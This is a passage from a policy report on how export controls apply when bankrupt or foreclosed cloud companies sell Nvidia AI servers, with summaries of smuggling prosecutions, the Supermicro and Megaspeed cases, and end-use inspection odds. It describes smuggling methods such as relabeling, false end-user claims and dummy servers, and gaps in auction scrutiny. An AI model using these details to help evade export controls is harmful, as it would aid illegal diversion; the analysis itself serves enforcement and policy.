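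The EAR bind a trustee who ships a controlled server abroad, just as they bind any other exporter. A separate federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 959(b), requires trustees to manage property according to the valid laws of the state where it is located, as an owner would have to. Courts disagree about whether that statute covers a trustee who is only selling property, but the dispute matters little here because the EAR are federal rules that apply to exporters directly. The Supreme Court took a similar view of safety rules in 1986, when it held that a trustee could not abandon contaminated property in violation of state laws that protected the public from identified hazards.

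Bankruptcy does not generally stop the government from enforcing such rules, either. The automatic stay blocks most lawsuits and seizures against a bankrupt company, but it has an exception for police and regulatory powers. The government still needs permission to collect a fine. BIS can revoke an export license without notice, stop a shipment at any stage, and order the return of goods already in transit.

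Federal lawyers often ask the judge to add a paragraph to the sale order saying that the order does not limit the government's regulatory powers. Naming the EAR in that paragraph would create no new duty, but it would make it harder for a buyer, or a broker who later handled the goods, to claim ignorance of the controls.

The A123 contract with Wanxiang has a clause with a similar purpose. If the transfer of an asset "is prohibited by any applicable Law", or needs a government consent that has not arrived, the rest of the sale goes ahead without that asset at the same price. This works well for a large deal with a few doubtful items, but less well if every item is doubtful. The clause also requires both sides to cooperate in giving Wanxiang the benefits of the asset while they wait. For accelerators, that could mean letting a Chinese buyer use the chips over the internet before a license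 arrives. The November 2026 rule deals with remote access.

Government agencies can get their own terms into a sale order. The contract refers to provisions in the A123 order about property and agreements involving the Department of Energy, which had helped pay for the company's factories. But that department had money at stake and was following the case, while BIS would first have to learn that a sale was happening.

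### Whether an export license passes to the buyer

A123 stated that it held no export licenses, so its sale did not raise the question of whether a license passes to the buyer. That question could arise if a neocloud that operates abroad goes bankrupt. For example, if a Texas company had a license to send 500 servers to its own data center in Malaysia and went bankrupt after shipping 300, whoever bought the other 200 would not automatically get permission to ship them.

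Under section 750.10 of the EAR, a license holder who wants to transfer a license must ask BIS in writing and wait for its approval. The letter must explain the reasons for the transfer, identify the legal document that transfers the assets and state whether the buyer is paying for the license. The buyer must be subject to US jurisdiction and accept full responsibility for the export. BIS will approve only one transfer per license. It does not transfer licenses for reexports, so a buyer could not take over a license to move servers from Malaysia to another foreign country.

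The trustee in the example could therefore transfer the license to an American buyer that planned to complete the same shipment, but not to a Malaysian buyer outside US jurisdiction. If the American buyer wanted to send the servers to a different customer, it would need a new license, because each license covers a particular transaction. Licenses also limit the quantity and value of the goods and generally expire after four years.

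If someone instead buys the company itself and keeps it running, the license holder still exists, so there may be nothing to transfer. BIS's *Website Notice on Transfers of Licenses* (2009) says that a merger or acquisition may affect a license if its holder disappears or stops exporting, and it tells companies planning such deals to check whether theirs would. However, a neocloud that comes under a Chinese parent company will need licenses it did not need before for deliveries outside the United States.

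### Sales without a US judge

A lender that repossesses servers can sell them under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in some form. The lender must first notify the borrower and certain other creditors, and ten days' notice is normally enough for a business loan. The lender can then sell the servers publicly or privately, all at once or in lots. The buyer receives the borrower's rights in the servers, free of that lender's claim and any lower-ranking claims, but a higher-ranking lender keeps its claim.

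Such a sale must be commercially reasonable. This rule protects the borrower, who may have to pay the shortfall if the servers sell for too little. A borrower might object if the lender rejected the highest bid because it suspected the bidder planned to export the chips. The lender would have a good answer, since Article 9 does not treat a sale as unreasonable merely because another buyer or date would have brought in more money. The lender could also answer that selling to that bidder might have broken federal law. Lenders therefore have some room to reject suspicious bidders, although Article 9 does not specifically require them to check a buyer's export plans.

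A foreclosure leaves much less of a public record than a bankruptcy. The $256.6 million that Wanxiang paid for A123's civilian business is public, and so are the terms of the sale. If a lender had repossessed the same equipment and sold it privately, the price and the buyer's name might never have become public. An investigator who later found a foreclosed neocloud's H100s in China would have to begin with the lender's private files.

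Once a US court has recognized a foreign insolvency case as the main proceeding, section 363 applies to the company's property in the United States. A US judge would therefore oversee a Singapore liquidator's sale of servers in Texas, but not of servers in Singapore.

Export rules are harder to enforce in a sale abroad. Courts generally do not enforce another country's regulatory laws, so a Singapore judge would probably not block a sale just because BIS had not licensed it. BIS can respond by fining the people involved or cutting them off from American goods. That threat matters more to a bank or a large accounting firm, which will want to do business with American companies again, than to a small buyer set up for a single purchase.

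### What CFIUS can review

CFIUS could review the A123 sale because Wanxiang was buying a working American business, with its factories, technology and customers. According to Cleary Gottlieb, companies in 2013 usually notified the committee voluntarily, but it could also review an unreported deal, even after closing. It could approve the deal, impose conditions or recommend that the president block or unwind it.

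Congress widened these powers in 2018 to cover some minority investments and some purchases of land, and made filing compulsory for certain deals. It also told the Treasury to clarify that the committee's authority covers deals arising from a bankruptcy or a default on debt. CFIUS would therefore have authority over a Chinese company's purchase of a failed US neocloud as a going concern, with its staff, customers and data centers, whether the seller was a trustee or a lender.

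A sale of servers alone is different, because CFIUS reviews takeovers of businesses, and equipment by itself is usually not a business. In one example in the Treasury's regulations, a foreign company buys inventory, land and machinery for export from separate American sellers. On those facts alone, it has not acquired a US business. In another example, a warehouse counts as a business if it comes with its staff, customer list and equipment, but not if it is empty.

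By that reasoning, CFIUS probably could not review the purchase of a few hundred H100s at a liquidator's auction by the US subsidiary of a Chinese company. It also could not review a purchase by an American broker, even of the whole neocloud, because the buyer would not be foreign.

A trustee can also sell parts of a company separately. The data center, customer contracts and newest servers might go to one large buyer after weeks of negotiation, with a CFIUS review if that buyer is foreign. The trustee might auction the older A100s, which the large buyer did not want, to several brokers the same month. Export controls would still apply to the A100s, but their sale would get much less scrutiny than the larger one.

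## US resellers charged with sending Nvidia chips to China

Several federal prosecutions involve accelerators that one American company first sold to another without needing an export license, as would happen in a liquidator's auction. None of the chips appears to have come from a liquidation, but the cases give some idea of how a buyer who plans to send chips to China looks to the seller, and how far such a buyer can get before anyone notices.

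The cases are at different stages, and most of what follows is still allegation. A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn account, which a judge has found sufficient for an arrest. An indictment means a grand jury found enough evidence to bring charges. A guilty plea is an admission only by the defendant who makes it. A judgment is the court's final decision, normally made at sentencing.

### Operation Gatekeeper

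Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from the Houston suburbs, founded Hao Global in November 2014. The company did nothing for ten years, according to the local news site Covering Katy. In October 2024 it began buying export-controlled chips, operating from a vacant office suite with a fake address. By May 2025 it had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth from one supplier in North Carolina.

The supplier was Lenovo, the computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China, a news magazine that reviewed the court documents, reports that Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s at about $23,000 each. The first order, for $10.8 million, was for 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a logistics company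 collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution center, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, was the customer for the second order, 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s for $55.6 million. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on January 15, 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit, less than 3 percent of the price. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents detained the first shipment in Atlanta in February.

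Hsu then began using a group of warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. The export paperwork described the chips as ordinary computer parts. Investigators found five such shipments, which went to Canada and probably on to China. They say Fanyue Gong, who owns a small technology company in New York, directed the relabeling. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong dates the alleged offenses from November 2023, almost a year before Hao Global's first purchase. Some of the pallets also came from a vendor in Massachusetts, so Hsu was probably not the network's only source.

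In early May 2025, a tip about pallets of GPUs in New Jersey exposed the warehouses. BIS sent an undercover agent and quietly removed the GPUs, and the smugglers thought thieves had taken them. A person connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return the chips. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-center company, allegedly organized a team to inspect them first. The ransom went into a government-controlled bank account. When the smugglers arrived with three trucks, agents detained the chips.

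Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hao Global had received more than $50 million that originated in China. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash. The often-repeated $160 million figure covers attempted exports as well as completed ones, so the chips that reached China were worth less, and their value isn't public. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for February 18, 2026. There appears to be no public report of the sentence.

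Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, and their trial was due to start in Houston on June 15, 2026. Hours after prosecutors announced the case in December 2025, President Trump complicated it by saying Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. One defendant's lawyers argued that records of the president's deliberations might help prove their client's innocence. Prosecutors answered that the chips still had no license at the time of the alleged shipments. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the government to hand over unpublished White House material and had indicated that a refusal would justify dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that he withdrew the order on June 15 and postponed the trial. There seems to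 have been no verdict since.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published on December 1, 2026, mentions guilty pleas, judgments and "one decision excluding key evidence" across five federal cases with 14 defendants. It does not identify the case in which evidence was excluded or give the reason. The decision is probably not Hoyt's June ruling, which concerned what prosecutors had to disclose to the defense and which he withdrew. It is unclear which court excluded the evidence and whether that prosecution continued.

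### Janford Realtor

In November 2025, federal agents arrested four men in a case involving Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that prosecutors say never took part in a real estate transaction. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) summarizes the indictment. Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned the company. With Jing Chen, they allegedly found customers in China, then placed orders through Janford and another US company.

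Prosecutors say the group sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one containing ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other containing 50 H200s. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) puts the wire payments from China at $3.89 million. What first led investigators to Janford isn't public.

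The fourth defendant, Brian Raymond, owned an Alabama distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's GPUs and allegedly supplied chips to the other defendants. Manufacturers rely on distributors to vet customers they don't deal with directly. If the charge is true, that check failed because the distributor was part of the scheme. Raymond also listed himself online as chief technology officer of Corvex, an AI cloud company. Corvex told Gerut that it had no part in the alleged conduct, that Raymond had been a consultant, and that it had withdrawn a job offer to him.

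Public reports give no plea or verdict for any of the four, but EconoTimes mentions judgments without saying which defendants received them. One or more of those judgments may be from the Tampa case.

Of the chips in these cases, the A100s are the most like what a liquidator would sell, because they are an older model. The 400 A100s would fill 50 ordinary servers, about the size of a small cloud company's fleet. Some may have been secondhand, but this isn't clear from the published accounts.

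### English, Kelly and Zheng

In the third case, no chips moved, according to prosecutors. Tommy Shad English of Atlanta, Matthew Kelly of New York and Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly began working together in May 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice says that in October 2023 English posed as the representative of a Thai company and ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, from a California hardware company for about $170 million. Prosecutors say the three meant to divert the chips to China.

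The order failed because of one company's compliance controls, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). A second order, for 500 servers, also failed. Much of the evidence against the men comes from messages quoted in court records, in which they discussed Chinese prices and how to convince compliance staff that the users were in Thailand. When Kelly drafted a pitch to potential partners in March 2024, Zheng allegedly told him to delete every reference to China, adding that "no one can hold it as evidence against us."

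Agents arrested Zheng on March 22, 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. All three faced criminal complaints, and the government had until June to bring formal charges. Public reports do not make clear whether it did. The messages, if genuine, are strong evidence of intent, but they give little indication of whether the three could have obtained the servers.

### Earthmade Computer

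The newest and largest of the four cases is against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server dealer near Los Angeles. Agents arrested him on October 1, 2026. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of controlled servers to China. The three counts are conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). The indictment is dated September 29, and no plea or verdict appears in later reports.

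Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought servers through Earthmade and sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with false documents that named permissible users. The servers then went to China. Two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. These payments were odd because shipping companies normally charge for moving goods. Earthmade's bank would have seen the payments, but the company that sold Earthmade the servers probably would not have.

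In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Another member of the group later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. That conversation is the only public clue to how the scheme was discovered. At that price, roughly $280,000 per server, $300 million would buy more than 1,000.

An FBI official said in the announcement that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, but the published details of the indictment mention only a buyer in China. Prosecutors have not named the servers' manufacturer. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* accuses two other Californians, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, of exporting AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China.

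Unlike Hao Global and Janford, Earthmade had a website offering a wide range of servers, and selling them was its ordinary business. An auction seller who looked it up would have found a computer dealer, so its buying computers would have seemed normal.

### How an auction purchase would compare

Most of the alleged schemes follow the same sequence. An American company buys the chips, someone lies to the seller about who will use them, and the chips go to a country that they can be exported to without a license, then on to China. English, Kelly and Zheng instead ordered in a Thai company's name. Their seller would have been dealing with a foreign customer from the start, which may be why its compliance staff checked more carefully. But Lenovo accepted Hsu's story about a user in Thailand, so a foreign destination doesn't guarantee a careful check.

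The purchase itself would be just as lawful at an auction, and probably easier. Lenovo's compliance team asked Hsu who would use the chips, but a trustee's sale includes no such check unless the seller chooses to add one.

Paying at auction could be harder. Hsu secured a $55.6 million order with $1.5 million of a customer's money. Auctioneers usually want a deposit before the bidding and the rest within days, so a company with no assets would need its Chinese customer to send nearly the whole price before knowing whether the bid had won. An established dealer with a line of credit would not have this problem. Auction terms therefore do more to exclude companies like Hao Global than companies like Earthmade.

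A smuggler who buys at auction may not need the second step, naming a false user. Brokers buy at auctions in order to resell, and they can say so. This also leaves prosecutors with less evidence. Hsu's lies to Lenovo helped prove that he knew the sales were illegal, but a broker who says only that the servers are for resale has told the auctioneer nothing false. The first provable lie might come weeks later, on an export form.

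An H100's source makes little difference once it is ready to ship. The exporter must declare it whether it came from Lenovo or a bankrupt neocloud, and BIS can stop it at the airport, as it did in Atlanta. The November 2026 rule has since closed one gap for chips from either source. According to EconoTimes, shipments to Malaysia and Singapore needed no license when Earthmade's left, but most buyers there now need one. Smugglers can still mislabel the contents, as Gatekeeper's relabelers did, or choose another country.

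A reseller can keep ordering the same new model for as long as the manufacturer will supply it, while a bankruptcy auction is a single sale of whatever one failed company owned. To get 7,000 matching chips at auction, a smuggling network would have to wait for a large neocloud to fail and break up. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst quoted by The Wire China, thinks schemes of Gatekeeper's size are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that leading AI developers need, but could supply research institutes or military users. Nvidia disputes the claim about military users, saying China has more than enough chips of its own for that purpose. On Heim's view, even a few hundred H100s from a small liquidation would be worth smuggling.

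Lower prices might also attract smugglers to liquidation sales. Hsu paid about $23,000 per chip. If a liquidator in a hurry sold used H100s for $12,500 each, the hypothetical price used earlier for a lender's quick sale, a smuggler would pay about $10,500 less per chip than Hsu did. How much of that saving became profit would depend on what Chinese buyers pay for used chips.

### What an auctioneer would notice

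An auctioneer could find some of the warning signs in these cases by checking a company register and the buyer's address, which is a small effort for a sale worth millions of dollars. Hao Global had been inactive for a decade and its office was empty. Janford wanted supercomputers, although its name was that of a real estate company.

The auctioneer also sees who collects the goods. When Hao Global bought chips supposedly for an American user, an international logistics company picked them up. That might have led Lenovo to ask questions, and a similar pickup might lead an auctioneer to do so, although auction buyers often send a shipping company and many have legitimate customers abroad.

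A manufacturer or its dealer can see much more. It has the customer's order history, so it would know that a company had gone from no purchases to $160 million in eight months. It can ask where the chips will run, and a real user can usually describe the building, because three hundred baseboards need servers, networking, cooling and several megawatts of power. The manufacturer may hear about the same supposed user from two dealers at once. After the sale, real users report faults and ask for repairs, which a smuggler has good reason to avoid.

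An auctioneer meets the buyer once and has none of this. Several signs that would stand out in a sale of new servers are also normal at an auction. Suppose half of all smugglers turn down installation and technical support, but only one honest buyer in 20 does. A refusal would then multiply a manufacturer's odds that it was dealing with a smuggler by ten. Auctioned goods usually come without support, so the auctioneer never sees whether a buyer would refuse it. The auctioneer also learns nothing when a buyer can't yet name a final customer, because that is odd for a cloud company but ordinary for a broker.

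Lenovo told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The court documents don't indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme, and Hsu's plea supports its account of the lies. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. The question is reasonable given the empty office and the idle company, though such signs are easier to see after a guilty plea.

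Nvidia says that it sells mainly to well-known partners, who work with it to comply with the rules, and that it gives no support or repairs for restricted products. It also says its own due diligence has led to prosecutions. *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) says US officials have reportedly been less satisfied with that diligence and have pointed to gaps in it. One customer's willingness to pay a $1 million ransom for a few pallets of smuggled parts also casts doubt on Nvidia's argument that a data center built from such parts is a "nonstarter".

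An auctioneer could also plead deception, but might have less evidence than Lenovo, which can point to the questions it asked and the false answers it received. An auctioneer who asked nothing would have no such record, and ignoring obvious warning signs can count as knowledge under the EAR. A one-page form asking each winning bidder to name the user and destination would cost almost nothing. Hsu would have lied on it, as he did to Lenovo, but it would at least have made a broker like Earthmade give a written account that investigators could later compare with the export papers.

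For now, much depends on tips. Grunewald says the person who reported the New Jersey pallets did so "out of the goodness of their heart", and points to a bill in Congress that could give people more incentive to report export violations. Such a reward could go to an auctioneer's warehouse staff as easily as a distributor's, since both see shipments leave.

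## Southeast Asian buyers whose servers could not be accounted for

An auctioneer cannot see what happens to a server after the buyer collects it, but a manufacturer or government can look for it later, as happened in two Southeast Asian cases. Prosecutors say that one company that bought $2.5 billion of servers showed inspectors replicas. The other, the Singapore neocloud Megaspeed, imported about 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and nobody has publicly accounted for all of them. Neither company was insolvent, but the cases are relevant because a liquidator, like an inspector, would start with the owner's records and whatever is in the building.

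### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men connected with Supermicro, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was not accused of wrongdoing, although it had violated export controls before.

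The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the allegations without naming Supermicro or the buyer, which prosecutors call Company-1. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told Company-1's executives what to order. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

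On this account, Company-1 was a pass-through company, meaning it bought goods as if it were the user and sent them on to someone else. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false documents to convince Supermicro's compliance staff that Company-1 was the real user. Liaw was a senior vice president at Supermicro, so the compliance staff were checking an order that one of the company's own leaders wanted approved.

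Company-1 spent $2.5 billion at Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, a figure that headlines often misreport as the value of the smuggled servers. Prosecutors say "massive quantities" of those servers reached China, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025. In that period, they allege, at least $510 million worth went there, about a fifth of what Company-1 spent over the two years. At the roughly $280,000 per server that Earthmade allegedly paid, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers. The true number is probably lower, since some of Company-1's servers held newer and more expensive chips.

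In August 2025 Supermicro audited a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China, and the defendants had staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were nonworking replicas, for inspection at Company-1's storage sites. Some of the same replicas were later set out for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared them by moving labels and serial numbers, and surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Department of Justice describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection and doesn't say whether the inspectors were deceived.

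Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). Three of the four counts were conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The fourth concerned obstruction of justice, which was not among the charges announced in March. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) dates the start of the scheme to about October 2023, while Freifeld's report dates it to 2024.

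Sun's plea makes it much harder to dispute that a scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw knew. Liaw denies the charges. Patel (2026) reported in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the trial had moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Liaw's lawyer had disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defense. Patel thinks Sun could testify for the prosecution. Chang was a fugitive when the case became public.

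### Smaller shipments through the region

Prosecutors in Taiwan reportedly issued an indictment in August 2026 over 130 servers with B300 chips, which would contain 1,040 GPUs at eight per server. Taiwan requires its own permits for exports of strategic high-tech goods, so its prosecutors don't have to rely on US law.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men, including executives of a cloud provider, with fraud. Prosecutors accused them of lying to server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' export controls, but deceiving a supplier is a crime there whatever the goods are. The charge requires a false statement to the seller, and someone buying from a liquidator may never need to make one.

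Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* later reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. One of the three men in the 2025 case was also a Chinese national, but it is unclear whether the two sets of charges are related.

The best public evidence of smaller flows comes from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Earlier, working with the New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan with restricted chips in them, and that had also exported similar hardware.

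The 50 shipments averaged $268,000, about the price of one of Earthmade's servers. Company-1 allegedly moved 38 times their combined value in three weeks. C4ADS thinks its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents. A smuggler who mislabels a shipment would escape that count, so the records probably overrepresent careless or small traders. Still, the records suggest that someone finds it worthwhile to send a single server through a third country. A broker who bought a few racks from a liquidator could trade on that scale without help from inside a manufacturer.

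### Megaspeed's imports

Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, around 136,000 units, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, as summarized by Thairath Online. More than half the units were from Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. C4ADS cites reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

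Nvidia reportedly cataloged only about 86,000 GPUs at the company. No public document appears to confirm that count, and it is much less certain than the import total. If both numbers are right, about 50,000 of the imported GPUs, or 37 percent, are missing from Nvidia's catalog.

The two numbers might not measure the same thing, because the "units" in customs records could be chips, boards or whole servers. They are probably GPUs, since $4.6 billion divided by 136,000 units is about $33,800 each, which is plausible for one recent GPU and far too low for a server. At that average price, the missing units would be worth around $1.7 billion.

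Some of the gap could have an innocent explanation. The import total combines two countries' records, so a server that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia might be counted twice. Nvidia might have visited only some of the sites, or made its count before the last deliveries. Megaspeed could also have lawfully resold or returned equipment. A full list of serial numbers would settle most of these questions, but none is public.

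In late 2024, BIS inspectors at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia found servers sealed in shipping crates when they were supposed to be running, according to Tom's Hardware. Observers also described a nearly empty office in Singapore and a small Malaysian storefront with no engineers. The crates worried US officials because crated servers are easy to send elsewhere. But a neocloud would also leave its servers in crates if they arrived before the building had power.

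*MegaSpeed*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, offers some support for both readings. It describes a "massive buildout" across Malaysia, which suggests that Megaspeed had real data centers to fill. The reviewers could not get access to any Megaspeed cloud service for testing, but they identify the Chinese technology company Alibaba as its primary customer, and a provider with one very large customer has little reason to let reviewers in.

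If Alibaba was the main customer, Megaspeed could have earned a great deal without sending any chips to China. A Chinese company could generally rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet without the hardware being exported to it, a gap that the November 2026 rule addresses. This makes large-scale smuggling by Megaspeed somewhat less likely, because smuggling would have risked a profitable and mostly lawful business, but it does not explain where 50,000 GPUs were.

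### Who owns Megaspeed

If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, it would have needed a US license for controlled chips, so its purchases could have been unlawful even if every server stayed in Malaysia.

Megaspeed was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It belonged to 7Road Holdings, a Chinese gaming company. Thairath Online reports two sales. Five months after the United States introduced its chip controls in October 2022, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, whom the article calls Megaspeed's founder. In November 2023, Huang's company sold it to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong.

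The license requirement for companies with Chinese parents also took effect that November. The timing is consistent with an attempt to remove a Chinese connection before buying more chips, but the company may have been sold for other reasons. The sale alone doesn't show who controlled the company afterward.

Reporters Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, could not establish where Tan was. They traced the address of Tan's company, Monster Investment, to a co-working space in western Singapore, where a receptionist had no record of it as a member. C4ADS concludes that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Public company records can rarely support a stronger claim, since a registered shareholder may be holding the shares for someone else.

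Nvidia disagreed, saying in late 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, that Nvidia staff had visited several sites, and that Nvidia had found no reason to believe chips had been diverted. It also said Megaspeed operated within US rules and called it a small commercial cloud, although Megaspeed had imported $4.6 billion of hardware.

### The inquiries so far

The Commerce Department started investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, but the public learned of this much later. In October 2025 the department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a copy of the New York Times article that brought the company wide attention. That month Senator Cotton's office wrote to the department asking it to begin one.

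On November 16, 2026, a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) finally gave the dates of the investigation. Investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

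Nvidia had therefore stopped selling to Megaspeed months before it publicly defended the company. These actions don't necessarily conflict, since a manufacturer might cut off a customer under investigation and still believe the customer is innocent. But buyers and lenders who relied on Nvidia's public statement were missing relevant information.

Megaspeed says it cooperated with the US inspections. It told reporters that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that the claims in the press lacked verifiable evidence. AFP's *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that the company was examining its export practices and welcomed "appropriate scrutiny". Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could be valuable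 if the firm matches serial numbers to suppliers' invoices and publishes the result. Only counting the GPUs in the racks would not make the comparison with the import records any clearer.

On November 23 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Suppliers need a license to send listed companies anything subject to U.S. export regulations (the EAR), and BIS will deny applications for these seven by default. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments made the decision, citing a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion.

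Some press accounts did not distinguish a finding of risk from the stronger finding that chips went to China. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026), for example, says US authorities allege that Megaspeed diverted chips. Bot Mutiny quotes the rule and found no such allegation in it, nor any report of criminal charges.

One of the other six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to CNBC, which cited Reuters. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted controlled chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on November 24 that the inquiries into Megaspeed were continuing and that companies should not use Singapore to get around American controls.

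### What an end-use check can establish

An end-use check is an inspection to confirm that exported goods are at the intended location and with the intended user. BIS can do one before granting a license, mainly to find out whether the proposed buyer is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. After shipment, inspectors visit the site, compare model and serial numbers with the export papers, see how the equipment is being used and question the people in charge.

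The inspectors may be export control officers, who are BIS staff posted to American embassies and consulates, or agents who fly in from the United States. They have no police powers abroad and need the host government's cooperation, which is why Singaporean officers accompanied the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed. If BIS cannot confirm that a company is genuine, it can place the company on its Unverified List. Exporters selling to that company must then do more paperwork and can no longer use some license exemptions. Since 2022, BIS policy has also allowed the agency to move a company to the stricter Entity List if the host government keeps blocking a check.

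BIS had about a dozen export control officers worldwide in the mid-2020s, and for part of that time one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. It may have added officers since. The officers are responsible for all controlled goods, including machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts. The joint statement on Megaspeed includes other signs of capacity. It reports 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration and an eighteenfold increase in export penalties over the Biden administration. Those figures measure enforcement after investigators find a violation, and are little evidence of how many servers anyone inspects.

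One officer would need about 35 weeks to count every server at a neocloud as large as Megaspeed, whose 136,000 GPUs would fill 17,000 servers at eight per server. This assumes the officer works 40 hours a week and takes five minutes to find each server and read its serial number.

Inspectors can detect large losses by checking a small sample of servers, as long as they choose the servers themselves. Suppose an inspector picks ten serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's sales records and asks to see those machines. If 37 percent of the servers are gone, there is only about a 1 percent chance that all ten are there. Smaller losses are much harder to detect. If 1 percent are gone, all ten will usually be there, and the inspector would need to check about 300 servers to have a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

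These odds hold only if the labels on the servers are accurate. The replicas in the Supermicro case were allegedly made to pass for the real servers. An inspector can also switch a server on and read the identification number stored in each GPU. That number is much harder to fake than a label, but reading it requires power, technical skill and the owner's cooperation, and servers in crates must be unpacked first.

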